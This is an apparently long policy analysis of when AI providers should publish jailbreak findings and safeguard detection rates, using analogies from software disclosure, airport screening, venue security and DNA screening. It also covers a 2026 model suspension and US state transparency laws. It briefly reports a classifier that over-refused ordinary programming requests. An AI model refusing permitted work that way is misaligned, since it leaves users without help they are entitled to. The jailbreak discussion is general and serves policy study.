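Publishing a safeguard's failure helps attackers most when the report includes the method and the provider has not yet fixed the problem, because people with no skill can then reuse an expert's work. Once the provider has fixed it, publishing the method is less dangerous and can help researchers design better safeguards. Some danger remains if the fix is incomplete or the method also works on other companies' models.

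Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates a company's security reasons for secrecy from its competitive ones. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because a provider with an embarrassing detection rate can claim that publishing it would help criminals. A regulator could test the claim by asking what an attacker would do differently after seeing the information. The provider would have a good answer for a working method of evading detection, and sometimes for detection rates by language, but usually not for an overall rate.

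### Attacks on published software flaws

Software companies have faced this problem for longer than AI providers. A researcher who finds a software flaw can publish it for everyone (full disclosure) or report it through a limited process that gives the company time to prepare a fix. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks on flaws disclosed in these two ways.

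After full disclosure of a software vulnerability, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks did not change. Ransbotham and Mitra (2016), in *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, add that attacks ended sooner.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to exploit a flaw, and each week 10% of the computers that are still vulnerable get the repair. Nearly every target is vulnerable in the first week, but only about 39% are in the tenth. The attempts can therefore do more damage if most of them come early, unless disclosure also persuades people to install the repair much faster.

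An AI provider can avoid some of this damage by fixing its model before publishing, because users don't have to install the fix themselves. If it publishes first, the finding about earlier attacks is a good reason to expect damage.

The effect of full disclosure was also larger in periods when researchers reported more flaws overall. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention. A provider that published a long list of unfixed failures on the day it released a new model could divide its own staff's attention in the same way.

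The study is a limited guide to AI. Flaws were not randomly assigned to full or limited disclosure, so the fully disclosed ones may have attracted attackers for other reasons. The study also covers particular software flaws, and a detection rate gives attackers nothing comparable to exploit. It therefore supports caution about publishing methods but provides little evidence about the effect of publishing detection rates.

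### How British venues advertise their security

The British government advises stadiums, stations and other public places on how to discourage attackers without helping them, an approach it calls security-minded communications. The advice comes mainly from the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) and its successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of the security service MI5.

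According to CPNI's *Hostile Reconnaissance* (2016), people who plan an attack usually study the target first, online and in person, because they want to be confident of success. The venue can influence what they learn about its security. CPNI advises venues to deny them useful details, detect them when they visit, and deter them by promoting both capabilities. It defines deterrence as promoting security in a way that leads attackers to expect that either their research or the attack itself will fail.

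NaCTSO's *Communication* (2020), since-withdrawn guidance from British counter-terrorism police, recommends that venues audit what they have already published, adapt anything that would help an attacker, and amplify their strengths. A venue should remove floor plans, the make and model of its screening equipment and the number of its cameras. But it could post a message thanking a camera operator who spotted a visitor in need of medical help, which would show visitors that staff care about them and show an attacker that somebody is watching the screens.

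CPNI gives a similar example of a venue that has just upgraded its cameras. The venue can publish a story about how well the cameras work and leave out the technical details. The story must be true, since attackers who discover a false claim may stop believing the venue's other claims.

NPSA's *Security-Minded Communications guidance* (2024) aims to make attackers believe that they will "almost certainly fail". ProtectUK, a police-run advice website, adds that the approach may divert attackers' attention elsewhere. Such displacement may benefit the owner of one stadium more than the country as a whole.

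There is little evidence that the messages deter attackers. NPSA tested a campaign called Security on Your Side at transport hubs, arenas and other public places in late 2023. City Security Magazine's *Security on your side* reports that 85% of people surveyed could recall its main messages and felt reassured, while 88% were not worried that an attack had become more likely. These results are good for the public, but they don't show how many attackers changed their plans.

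NPSA's *Security On Your Side Implementation Guide* (2024) mentions that experienced "proxy hostiles", people playing attackers, also carried out reconnaissance in trials, but it gives no results. It suggests that venues judge their own campaigns by surveys, social media activity, staff impressions and the number of suspicious incidents people report. A rise in reports could mean that the public is more alert, that more attackers are visiting, or both.

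A provider that followed this advice would announce that it monitors conversations, bans people and pays experts to attack its models. It would withhold the exact rules that trigger a flag and the kinds of requests its classifiers handle badly. The advice gives much less support for publishing failure rates, because NaCTSO tells venues to respond to bad news about their security with messages that counter the apparent weakness.

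Two differences limit how far providers should copy the venues. First, an attacker has to visit a stadium to test how its guards react, and may be noticed on each visit. A chatbot user can test the safeguards from home, so withholding information protects a chatbot for less time. Second, customers and regulators need to know an AI model's weaknesses to decide whether it is safe enough to use, whereas football supporters rarely compare stadiums' security failures when choosing a match.

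### The leak about US airport screening

On 1 June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover agents had taken mock explosives or weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Associated Press (2015) noted that ABC relied on anonymous officials and that Jeh Johnson, the secretary of homeland security, would not describe the classified results. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests* (2015), officials confirmed the figure to CNN.

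The screeners had detected about 4% of the test items in 70 tests (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 12%), so bad luck does not explain the low rate. The leak gave would-be attackers the overall detection rate for the most important safeguard at US airports, but not the methods the agents had used to get past it.

John Roth, the department's inspector general, later testified publicly in *TSA* (Roth, 2015) that auditors with no special knowledge or training had carried out the tests. He said the results were consistent across all eight airports, with failures in technology, procedures and human judgement. He kept the failure rate secret, as the law required, but an attacker might have found his description almost as encouraging as the rate.

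No publicly known attacker used the leak to bring down a US flight, but attacks on aircraft are so rare that there might have been none anyway. An attacker also needs a working bomb and has to expect that police, informants or other layers of security could stop him before he reaches the checkpoint. He can't test the checkpoint repeatedly from home, as someone can with a chatbot.

There is more evidence about efforts to fix the failures. Johnson ordered the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, to revise its procedures, retrain officers and retest its equipment. *Head Of TSA Reassigned After Tests Reveal Security Failures* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2015) reported that he also reassigned the agency's acting head. In June 2016, *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016) listed 22 major corrective actions that the TSA had taken or planned. Roth was satisfied with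 the response, even though 21 of the 22 recommendations were still open.

Johnson may have acted before the leak, so it may not have prompted these changes. Roth testified that within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results, Johnson summoned the TSA's leaders and demanded a plan. Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says* reports that the TSA's internal tests had produced similar results, so the agency didn't learn of the problem from the leak either.

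But secret warnings had achieved little before. Roth's office had carried out eight covert audits since 2004. One in 2014 found that checked-baggage screening had not improved since 2009, despite more than $550 million of spending. Roth told the Senate that the agency's response in 2015 was significant, unlike its response to earlier tests. Publicity may have caused the change by keeping pressure on the agency, but more receptive leadership could also explain it.

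The repairs were also incomplete. Roth's office tested checkpoints again and found weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures (DHS OIG, 2017). A source told ABC News that the results were better than in 2015 (Good Morning America), but lawmakers still called them poor.

The GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) then examined a process that the TSA created in 2015 to deal with such weaknesses. TSA inspectors had submitted nine of them, and by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any. For some, the TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should begin the work. The GAO published these facts but left out what the weaknesses were and how often the tests had succeeded. The TSA later set deadlines, including 60 days to put someone in charge of each weakness, and carried out all nine of the GAO's recommendations.

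This is a useful model for reporting unfixed failures. The public learned that the agency had been slow to deal with nine weaknesses, which was enough to press for a better process. Attackers gained little, because anyone who had followed the news since 2015 already knew that the checkpoints had weaknesses.

A more recent case shows how secrecy can obstruct repairs. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the department had restricted a key finding from another covert audit to 13 people, none of them a leader of the TSA, which would have had to correct the problem. The inspector general asked the department to lift the restriction, but nearly five months after the final report the TSA had not given its required response. Swire's military case assumes that defenders can share a secret among themselves and act on it. Here the department withheld the finding from the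 TSA's leaders, so an attacker who discovered the weakness independently would have had longer to use it.

### The gap in DNA screening

Biologists can order custom DNA from specialized companies. Many of these companies use software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences, to prevent someone from ordering part of a toxin or dangerous virus. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (*Science*, October 2025) that AI design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the screening software did not reliably detect.

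Before they published the gap, the researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, privately alerted the people who could repair the software and worked with them on updates. The updated tools caught about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to keep their dangerous function. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins or test whether they were harmful.

The published paper describes the problem and the improvement, but the most sensitive data and code are available only through managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, reviews each request and decides whether to grant it. Scientists it approves can check the work or build on it, while someone who has read only the paper lacks the material most useful for repeating it.

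No harm from the disclosure is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that publishing was safe, because an attempt to exploit the gap might remain secret for years and few people have the skill to turn a DNA order into a weapon. The evidence of repair is much stronger, but the private warnings led to most of the repairs. Publication mainly added outside scrutiny and gave any company still using the older software a reason to update it.

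The researchers also published that the updated tools missed about 3% of the most worrying versions. Publishing this was a reasonable risk by Swire's test. Screening companies and governments learned that they still needed other protections, such as checking who their customers were. An attacker who read the result would know that a gap remained, but would have to find it by placing orders with companies that may ask for a name, an address and a reason.

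## Could a provider deter more misuse by overstating its safeguards?

The team that repaired DNA screening disclosed that the updated tools still missed about 3% of the most worrying sequences. Claiming that they caught everything might have deterred more people. An AI provider faces the same temptation to exaggerate whenever a red team gets past its safeguards, and in some circumstances an exaggerated figure could prevent harm.

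### The arithmetic of a false claim

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who might misuse a model, 100 try if they believe the safeguards catch 90% of attempts. The safeguards actually catch 60%, so 40 succeed. If the provider publishes the true rate, 300 try and 120 succeed. Falsely claiming 90% therefore prevents 80 successful attempts. These numbers and the others in the table are invented.

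| What the provider does | Rate people believe | Attempts | True rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims 90% | 90% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| Publishes the true rate | 60% | 300 | 60% | 120 |
| Publishes the true rate, then makes repairs without announcing them | 60% | 300 | 87% | About 40 |
| Publishes the true rate, makes repairs and publishes the new rate | 78% | 180 | 78% | About 40 |
| Claims 90% and makes repairs in secret | 90% | 100 | 87% | 13 |
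| Claims 90% until outsiders expose the claim | 30% | 500 | 60% | 200 |

If 300 people still try, honest reporting breaks even only if it leads to repairs that raise the detection rate to about 87%. But a provider that made repairs would presumably publish the new rate too, so fewer people would try. If attempts fall steadily as the believed rate rises, the break-even point is about 78%.

A dishonest provider can also repair its safeguards. If it claimed 90% and secretly raised the true rate to 87%, only 13 people would succeed. The case for honesty therefore depends on honesty leading to repairs that would not have happened otherwise. The airport audits offer some evidence that it can.

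The case for overstating depends most on the assumption that attempts triple when the believed detection rate falls from 90% to 60%. Nobody has measured this for AI, and evidence from other fields gives reason to doubt such a strong response. Kleck and his co-authors found almost no connection between people's beliefs about punishment and the official records. Firms in Uruguay paid more tax after the authorities told them their true chance of an audit, which was fairly low. If publishing the true rate raised attempts only from 100 to 120, 48 people would succeed instead of 40, and the repairs would need to raise the detection rate only to 67% to bring that number back to 40.

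Displacement weakens the case further. The false claim deters 200 people. If half of them turn to an unprotected model and 80% of those succeed, they add 80 successes, which cancels the claim's benefit.

### When can a weak defence pass for a strong one?

Heitzenrater and colleagues studied bluffing with a signalling game, a model in which one player has private information and takes an action that may reveal it. Their example is a home wireless network. Some owners have turned on encryption, which keeps attackers out, and others have not. Any owner can hide the network's name, which does almost nothing to stop an attack. The attacker can see whether the name is hidden but not whether the network is encrypted.

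Suppose a successful attack gains the attacker 100 and loses the owner 100, and each attempt takes effort worth 10. An attempt always succeeds on an insecure network and succeeds 5% of the time on a secure one. The attacker expects to gain 90 from attacking an insecure network and to lose 5 from attacking a secure one, so a sign of security is enough to send him elsewhere.

A hidden name is such a sign if only secure owners bother to hide it. In the example, the effort of hiding the name must be equivalent to a loss of less than 5 (the average loss from an attack) for a secure owner and more than 100 for an insecure one. Heitzenrater and colleagues think the effort can differ this much because some owners know more than others. Someone who has set up encryption can hide the name easily, while someone who just plugged in the router may find learning how to do it more trouble than cancelling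 a stolen credit card.

If the attacker takes a hidden name as a sign of security, an insecure owner can escape attack by hiding the name too. A weak AI provider that claims to have strong safeguards is hoping for the same result, but this works only while few do it. As hiding the name gets easier for insecure owners, more of them do it, the attacker stops treating a hidden name as a sign of security, and secure owners face attacks as well.

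A provider with weak safeguards can boast on its website as easily as one with strong safeguards, so would-be misusers have little reason to believe the boast. Heitzenrater and colleagues mention bug bounties as a more credible signal, because a company with poor software could go bankrupt paying them. A provider that promised $25,000 for every universal jailbreak would pay $25,000 if its safeguards had one such weakness and $5 million if they had 200. A weak provider could still cheat by rejecting valid reports, so the signal is more convincing if someone else judges them.

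Bluffing also requires that attacks take effort. If the effort in the example fell below 5, attacking even a secure network would be worthwhile and a hidden name would make no difference. Heitzenrater and colleagues noticed in 2015 that software was reducing attacks on wireless networks to pointing and clicking, and sending a request to a chatbot is about as easy.

They also describe an outcome in which nobody signals and the attacker stays away because most networks are secure. They put the threshold at half of networks and cite a finding that 61% of home routers were secure in 2006. That threshold seems too low for many attackers. In the example, if 60% of networks were secure, a random attack would still gain 33 on average (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 100 − 10). Staying away would make sense only if about 95% were secure. A threshold near one half fits attackers who must spend about half of what they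 hope to gain.

A provider with weak safeguards can therefore rely on its industry's good reputation to deter misuse only if nearly all its competitors have strong safeguards, at least when attacks require few resources. That condition did not hold in FAR.AI's tests, which found universal jailbreaks on two of four leading models.

Heitzenrater and colleagues limit their conclusions to attackers with little skill and no particular target. They add that weak signals have no value if nobody is secure, because weak defenders then have no one to imitate. They also discuss an earlier model by Cremonini and Nizovtsev, in which attackers treat all defenders alike because they can't tell strong ones from weak ones. This helps weak defenders at the expense of strong ones, who have less reason to invest in security. If every provider exaggerated, a company that improved its safeguards might deter no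 more people than one that only claimed to have done so.

### How much exaggeration can people believe?

A provider can sometimes influence people even when they know it is trying to impress them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result.

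A perfect investigation leads the judge to convict only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works.

The same calculation applies to safeguards. Imagine that 30 of 100 providers have strong safeguards, and that attackers give up on a provider if they think its safeguards are at least 50% likely to be strong. Without any test results, the attackers put that chance at 30% for every provider and attack them all. If a perfectly accurate test shows which providers have strong safeguards, the attackers leave those 30 alone.

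An easier test would pass all 30 strong providers and 30 of the 70 weak ones. Half of the 60 that pass would be strong, which is just enough to make attackers give up. The easier test would deter attacks on 60% of providers, compared with 30% for the accurate one.

Each provider in this example commits to an easy test before knowing the result and then publishes whatever it finds, so none of them lies. Real companies could make a test easy by hiring unskilled testers or giving them too little time, which is harder to spot than an invented percentage.

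The benefit can disappear if attackers are slightly bolder than expected. If they give up only when a provider is at least 55% likely to have strong safeguards, passing the easy test deters nobody, while passing the accurate test still protects the 30 strong providers. The easy test also leaves customers worse off, because half of the providers that pass it have weak safeguards.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender of a message cannot distort or conceal a result after seeing it. Without that commitment, all 70 weak providers would claim to be strong. Attackers would learn nothing from the claim, so they would still believe that each provider had a 30% chance of being strong, and they would attack everyone. Even the strong providers would lose the deterrence that accurate tests had given them.

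A provider might be able to alter only some of its results, which would place it between full commitment and none. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank that publishes reports to encourage a firm to invest. A weaker bank has less influence because the firm no longer takes its messages at face value.

If weak providers could change one in three failed tests into a pass, about 43 of them would claim to have passed the easy test. A provider claiming a pass would then be only 41% likely to be strong, and attackers would ignore the claim. With the accurate test, about 23 weak providers would falsely claim a pass. A provider claiming one would be about 56% likely to be strong, which is still enough to make attackers give up. The test therefore has to be stricter when companies can tamper with results more easily.

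Saying nothing could deter more people than either test if attackers already think safeguards are strong. If attackers knew that 60 of the 100 providers were strong, but not which ones, they would attack none of them until a test revealed the weak ones. Attackers might also overestimate safeguards, as firms in Uruguay overestimated their chance of an audit. In theory, publishing an accurate figure would then weaken deterrence, though the letters in Uruguay had the opposite effect.

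### How people discover a bluff

A chatbot user can check a claimed detection rate by making attempts. He might start out 90% sure that the safeguards catch 90% of attempts, and think the only alternative is 60%. If he makes ten independent attempts and the safeguards catch six, that result is about 22 times as likely at a true rate of 60% as at 90%, so he should then be only 29% sure of the provider's claim. Bans may stop him before the tenth attempt, but members of cybercrime forums can combine their results.

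When someone publishes a jailbreak, people learn faster that the safeguards can fail, because they don't have to test the safeguards themselves. The provider also can't stop outsiders from publishing their own tests, as FAR.AI and the GAO did.

Once people discover the bluff, they may believe the provider less than if it had been honest from the start. In the last row of the table, 500 people try and 200 succeed, compared with 120 if the provider had published the true rate. If those figures hold, bluffing leads to less misuse than publishing the true rate and leaving the safeguards unrepaired only when the chance of exposure is below one half. The provider would also find it harder to convince people that it had later improved its safeguards.

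Customers make decisions based on the exaggeration before anyone discovers it. A company that expects 1,000 harmful attempts a year on its customer service chatbot would prepare for 100 successes and get 400. It might also drop some of its own checks that would have caught some of them. A regulator could allow a release that it would have delayed if it had known the true rate. The provider could also be breaking laws against misleading statements.

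The provider may also mislead its own staff. If emergency planners see 100 attempts and believe the published claim that safeguards block 90%, they expect ten successes when there are really 40. If the overstatement stops deterring people and attempts rise to 500, there will be 200 successes, 20 times what they planned for. Executives could avoid this by telling staff the true rate, but every person who knows it could leak it. If they tell only a small group, the engineers who could repair the safeguards may not know how badly repairs are needed.

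### Announcing where the safeguards are strong

A provider can deter misuse without lying if it announces only where its safeguards are strong. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used the example of police trying to stop speeding to study whether schools should announce what an exam will cover. He concluded that incentives need to be concentrated where the people they target find it hard to respond, so schools should tell students who find learning difficult exactly what the exam requires.

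The same reasoning helps a provider with limited staff. Suppose its reviewers can catch either 40% of misuse in each of ten areas, or 80% in five areas and none in the other five. In the earlier example, a person who would lose only an account gave up if the perceived detection rate was above 79%. If the reviewers cover all ten areas, everyone expects a rate of 40% and nobody gives up. If the provider covers only five areas and names them, it deters people in those five.

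A heavier penalty reverses the result. When the penalty for getting caught was 400 instead of 20, the break-even point was 19%, so expecting to be caught 40% of the time would deter people in all ten areas. If the provider named the five areas with the strongest safeguards, people in the other five would learn that they could go ahead. A provider may therefore do better by advertising its strongest safeguards if it can only close accounts, and by staying vague if its users fear prosecution.

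Advertising works best if people can't easily switch to another area of misuse. Someone planning to release a toxin won't switch to credit card fraud just because the provider watches for it less closely, but someone who wants money may choose between several kinds of fraud. The provider would also have to choose its areas by how much harm misuse in each could cause, since neglecting any of them allows some harm.

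Anthropic announces that Fable models have extra safeguards in biology and hacking. If this claim is true, people who test it are more likely to find evidence for it than against it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

A provider that admits its safeguards are imperfect can face government restrictions, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both.

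Anthropic had not claimed that Fable 5's safeguards were perfect. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), red teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking them and found no universal jailbreak. At launch the company also said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company as saying the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

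The warning that led to the controls came from another company, Amazon. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the safeguards, and that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the government's response. Amazon declined to discuss the matter. *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, in the Financial Express, cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

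The two sides describe the next day differently. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, in The Straits Times, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. However, iTnews, which also relied on a copy of the letter, reports that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in China,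 Russia or elsewhere obtaining the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government blamed Anthropic's response to the jailbreak. According to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Financial Express relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic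 said officials had never raised the matter with it.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the small Haiku 4.5.

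If these tests are accurate, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders gave it some support. More than 80 cyber security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that the information was much more useful to defenders than to attackers. The article also criticises the government for acting on a report that the public could not read.

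The government eased the restrictions in two steps. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 on 26 June because he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

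Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much. According to Anthropic, the government's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On that account, the new classifier inconvenienced programmers and did little to reduce danger, but it helped to end a political dispute.

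### Did Anthropic pay for admitting failures?

Another provider might conclude from this episode that admitting failures is pointless. Anthropic had warned that narrow jailbreaks existed, yet its newest model was still suspended for almost three weeks after somebody found one. The suspension came at an especially bad time because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. To avoid a similar suspension, a provider may search less thoroughly for jailbreaks, or make its safeguards so strict that no embarrassing example reaches the government.

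But Amazon found the jailbreak and told the government about it, so Anthropic's admission did not cause the suspension, and silence would not have protected the company. If Anthropic had claimed that nobody could jailbreak Fable 5, Amazon would have disproved the claim within days, and officials would have had more reason to distrust Anthropic.

The episode suggests that a general admission is not enough. Officials who hear of a jailbreak need to know quickly how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, and Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale was partly its answer. The company also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test new safeguards. A provider that reports a jailbreak first, with a severity rating and a repair plan, has a better chance of shaping the response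 than one that has to dispute a competitor's report.

One case can't support firm conclusions, and this one is especially weak evidence because the government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist. It did so after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Reuters relayed a report that the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI firms. A provider on better terms with the government might have received a request for repairs instead of an order.

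The suspension also publicly revealed that Fable 5 had a weakness, which could have attracted people who wanted to misuse it. Anthropic's September threat report contains little evidence of this, but the company had strengthened the safeguards before the model returned.

### Fear of lawsuits

Providers may also keep quiet because they fear lawsuits. AI Frontiers cites a 2024 warning by legal scholars that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence by showing that the developer knew about a danger.

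Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, suspects this fear helps explain why some companies ignore reports of jailbreaks. In October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One such case isn't enough to establish whether the company feared creating a record or had too few people reading the inbox.

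Ignoring reports is also a poor legal defence. Barton-Cooper's email exists whether or not xAI answered it, and a court might view a company that ignored a warning less favourably than one that investigated it. A company would be better protected if it never learned of the misuse. If OpenAI had never noticed the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account, British Columbia would have had to argue in its lawsuit that the company should have noticed it. A provider worried about such lawsuits could decide to monitor less, which would reduce both its true and its published detection rates.

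OpenAI has shown that liability matters to it. In April 2026 the company testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm involving their most advanced models. It withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Agreements with researchers can also keep failures secret. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's permission. Secrecy protects the public until a jailbreak is repaired, but after that it mostly protects the company's reputation.

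The companies also grade the reports themselves, and AI Frontiers points out that they have a reason to play down serious ones, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. It proposes letting an independent expert hear appeals and publishing how often a company overrules the expert. That would make it harder for a company to present serious failures as minor. Adam Gleave, the article's other writer, runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so his organisation might benefit from more outside scrutiny. But the article's complaints about the terms of the bounty programmes are easy to check, because both companies publish those terms.

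Outside pressure can make a company more open. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic created a channel for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking, with no non-disclosure agreement required. Researchers who use it may publish their findings once they agree on timing with Anthropic, and may warn other affected providers. Anthropic kept its stricter rules for weapons jailbreaks. AI Frontiers attributes the different rules to the government's intervention over hacking rather than to any difference in danger.

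### Why a provider might publish bad results

A provider that publishes its failures can make its successes more believable. Anthropic's report that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak is more convincing because it also lists 11 possible breaches. A provider with weak safeguards would find it hard to imitate this, since a full account would list many more failures, and more serious ones.

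Competition can also push providers to publish. Suppose auditors have measured detection rates of 90%, 70% and 50% at three companies, and customers know the three rates but not which company has which. The strongest company publishes its result to win business. Customers then expect a rate of 60% from each of the other two, the average of 70% and 50%, so the second company gains by revealing its 70%. Everyone can now work out that the third company's rate is 50%, including people looking for the weakest safeguards, so silence no longer helps the third company deter them.

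This pressure depends on whether outsiders can check the figures and know that every provider has them. A provider that has never measured its detection rate can truthfully say it has nothing to publish, and customers can't tell whether the rate is good or bad. Fear of lawsuits gives providers another reason not to measure, so competition may do little to expose the weakest ones unless someone requires them to run the tests.

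## Who should see which results?

Laws in three US states now require large AI developers to publish information about catastrophic risks from their models, but none requires a detection rate, so a provider that has never measured how much misuse it misses can comply with all three. The laws settle other questions about safeguard results, including what a provider may black out, what it must tell the authorities, and whether it may exaggerate.

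### What the states make public

California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the unofficial copy of the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outsiders to test whether their safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played, all of which can go in a system card.

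The law doesn't specify any measurement, so providers could summarise their results in ways that readers can't compare. One could give the hours its red teams spent and the failures they found, while another could write a paragraph concluding that the risk is acceptable.

The law also covers only a small part of misuse. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model has to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A hack in which a person directs the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, as do ordinary fraud committed with a chatbot, child abuse images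 made with one, and the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A provider could leave such cases out of its transparency reports without breaking the law.

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, which keeps the reports confidential. Legislators justified the confidentiality by noting that publishing such reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The list of incidents includes harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that injures someone, but not the discovery of a universal jailbreak. If a red team finds one that draws out help with biological weapons, and nobody has used it to cause harm, the provider doesn't have to report it as an incident.

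New York and Illinois have copied most of this, including the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July. The laws differ mainly on deadlines and audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
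|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| First yearly summary of incidents from the state | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

New York could require developers to report detection rates without passing another law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. For example, the office could require large developers to measure how often their safeguards miss requests about biological weapons and publish the result with its margin of error. It would first have to solve the measurement problems that make such rates hard to compare.

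### Redactions and audits

All three states let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years.

The method behind an unfixed jailbreak clearly qualifies for redaction. A poor detection rate usually doesn't, because embarrassment is not a permitted reason, but a company could try to argue that its test results are a trade secret. Redactions don't need advance approval, so in California and New York an unjustified one might go unnoticed unless the attorney general investigates.

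Illinois has a partial remedy in its yearly audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published. The developer may insist that this happen on its own premises and that the auditor take no notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

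The state may see less than the auditor does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the same grounds for redaction apply if they ask for access. A private auditor could therefore know about a serious weakness that public safety officials have not been told about.

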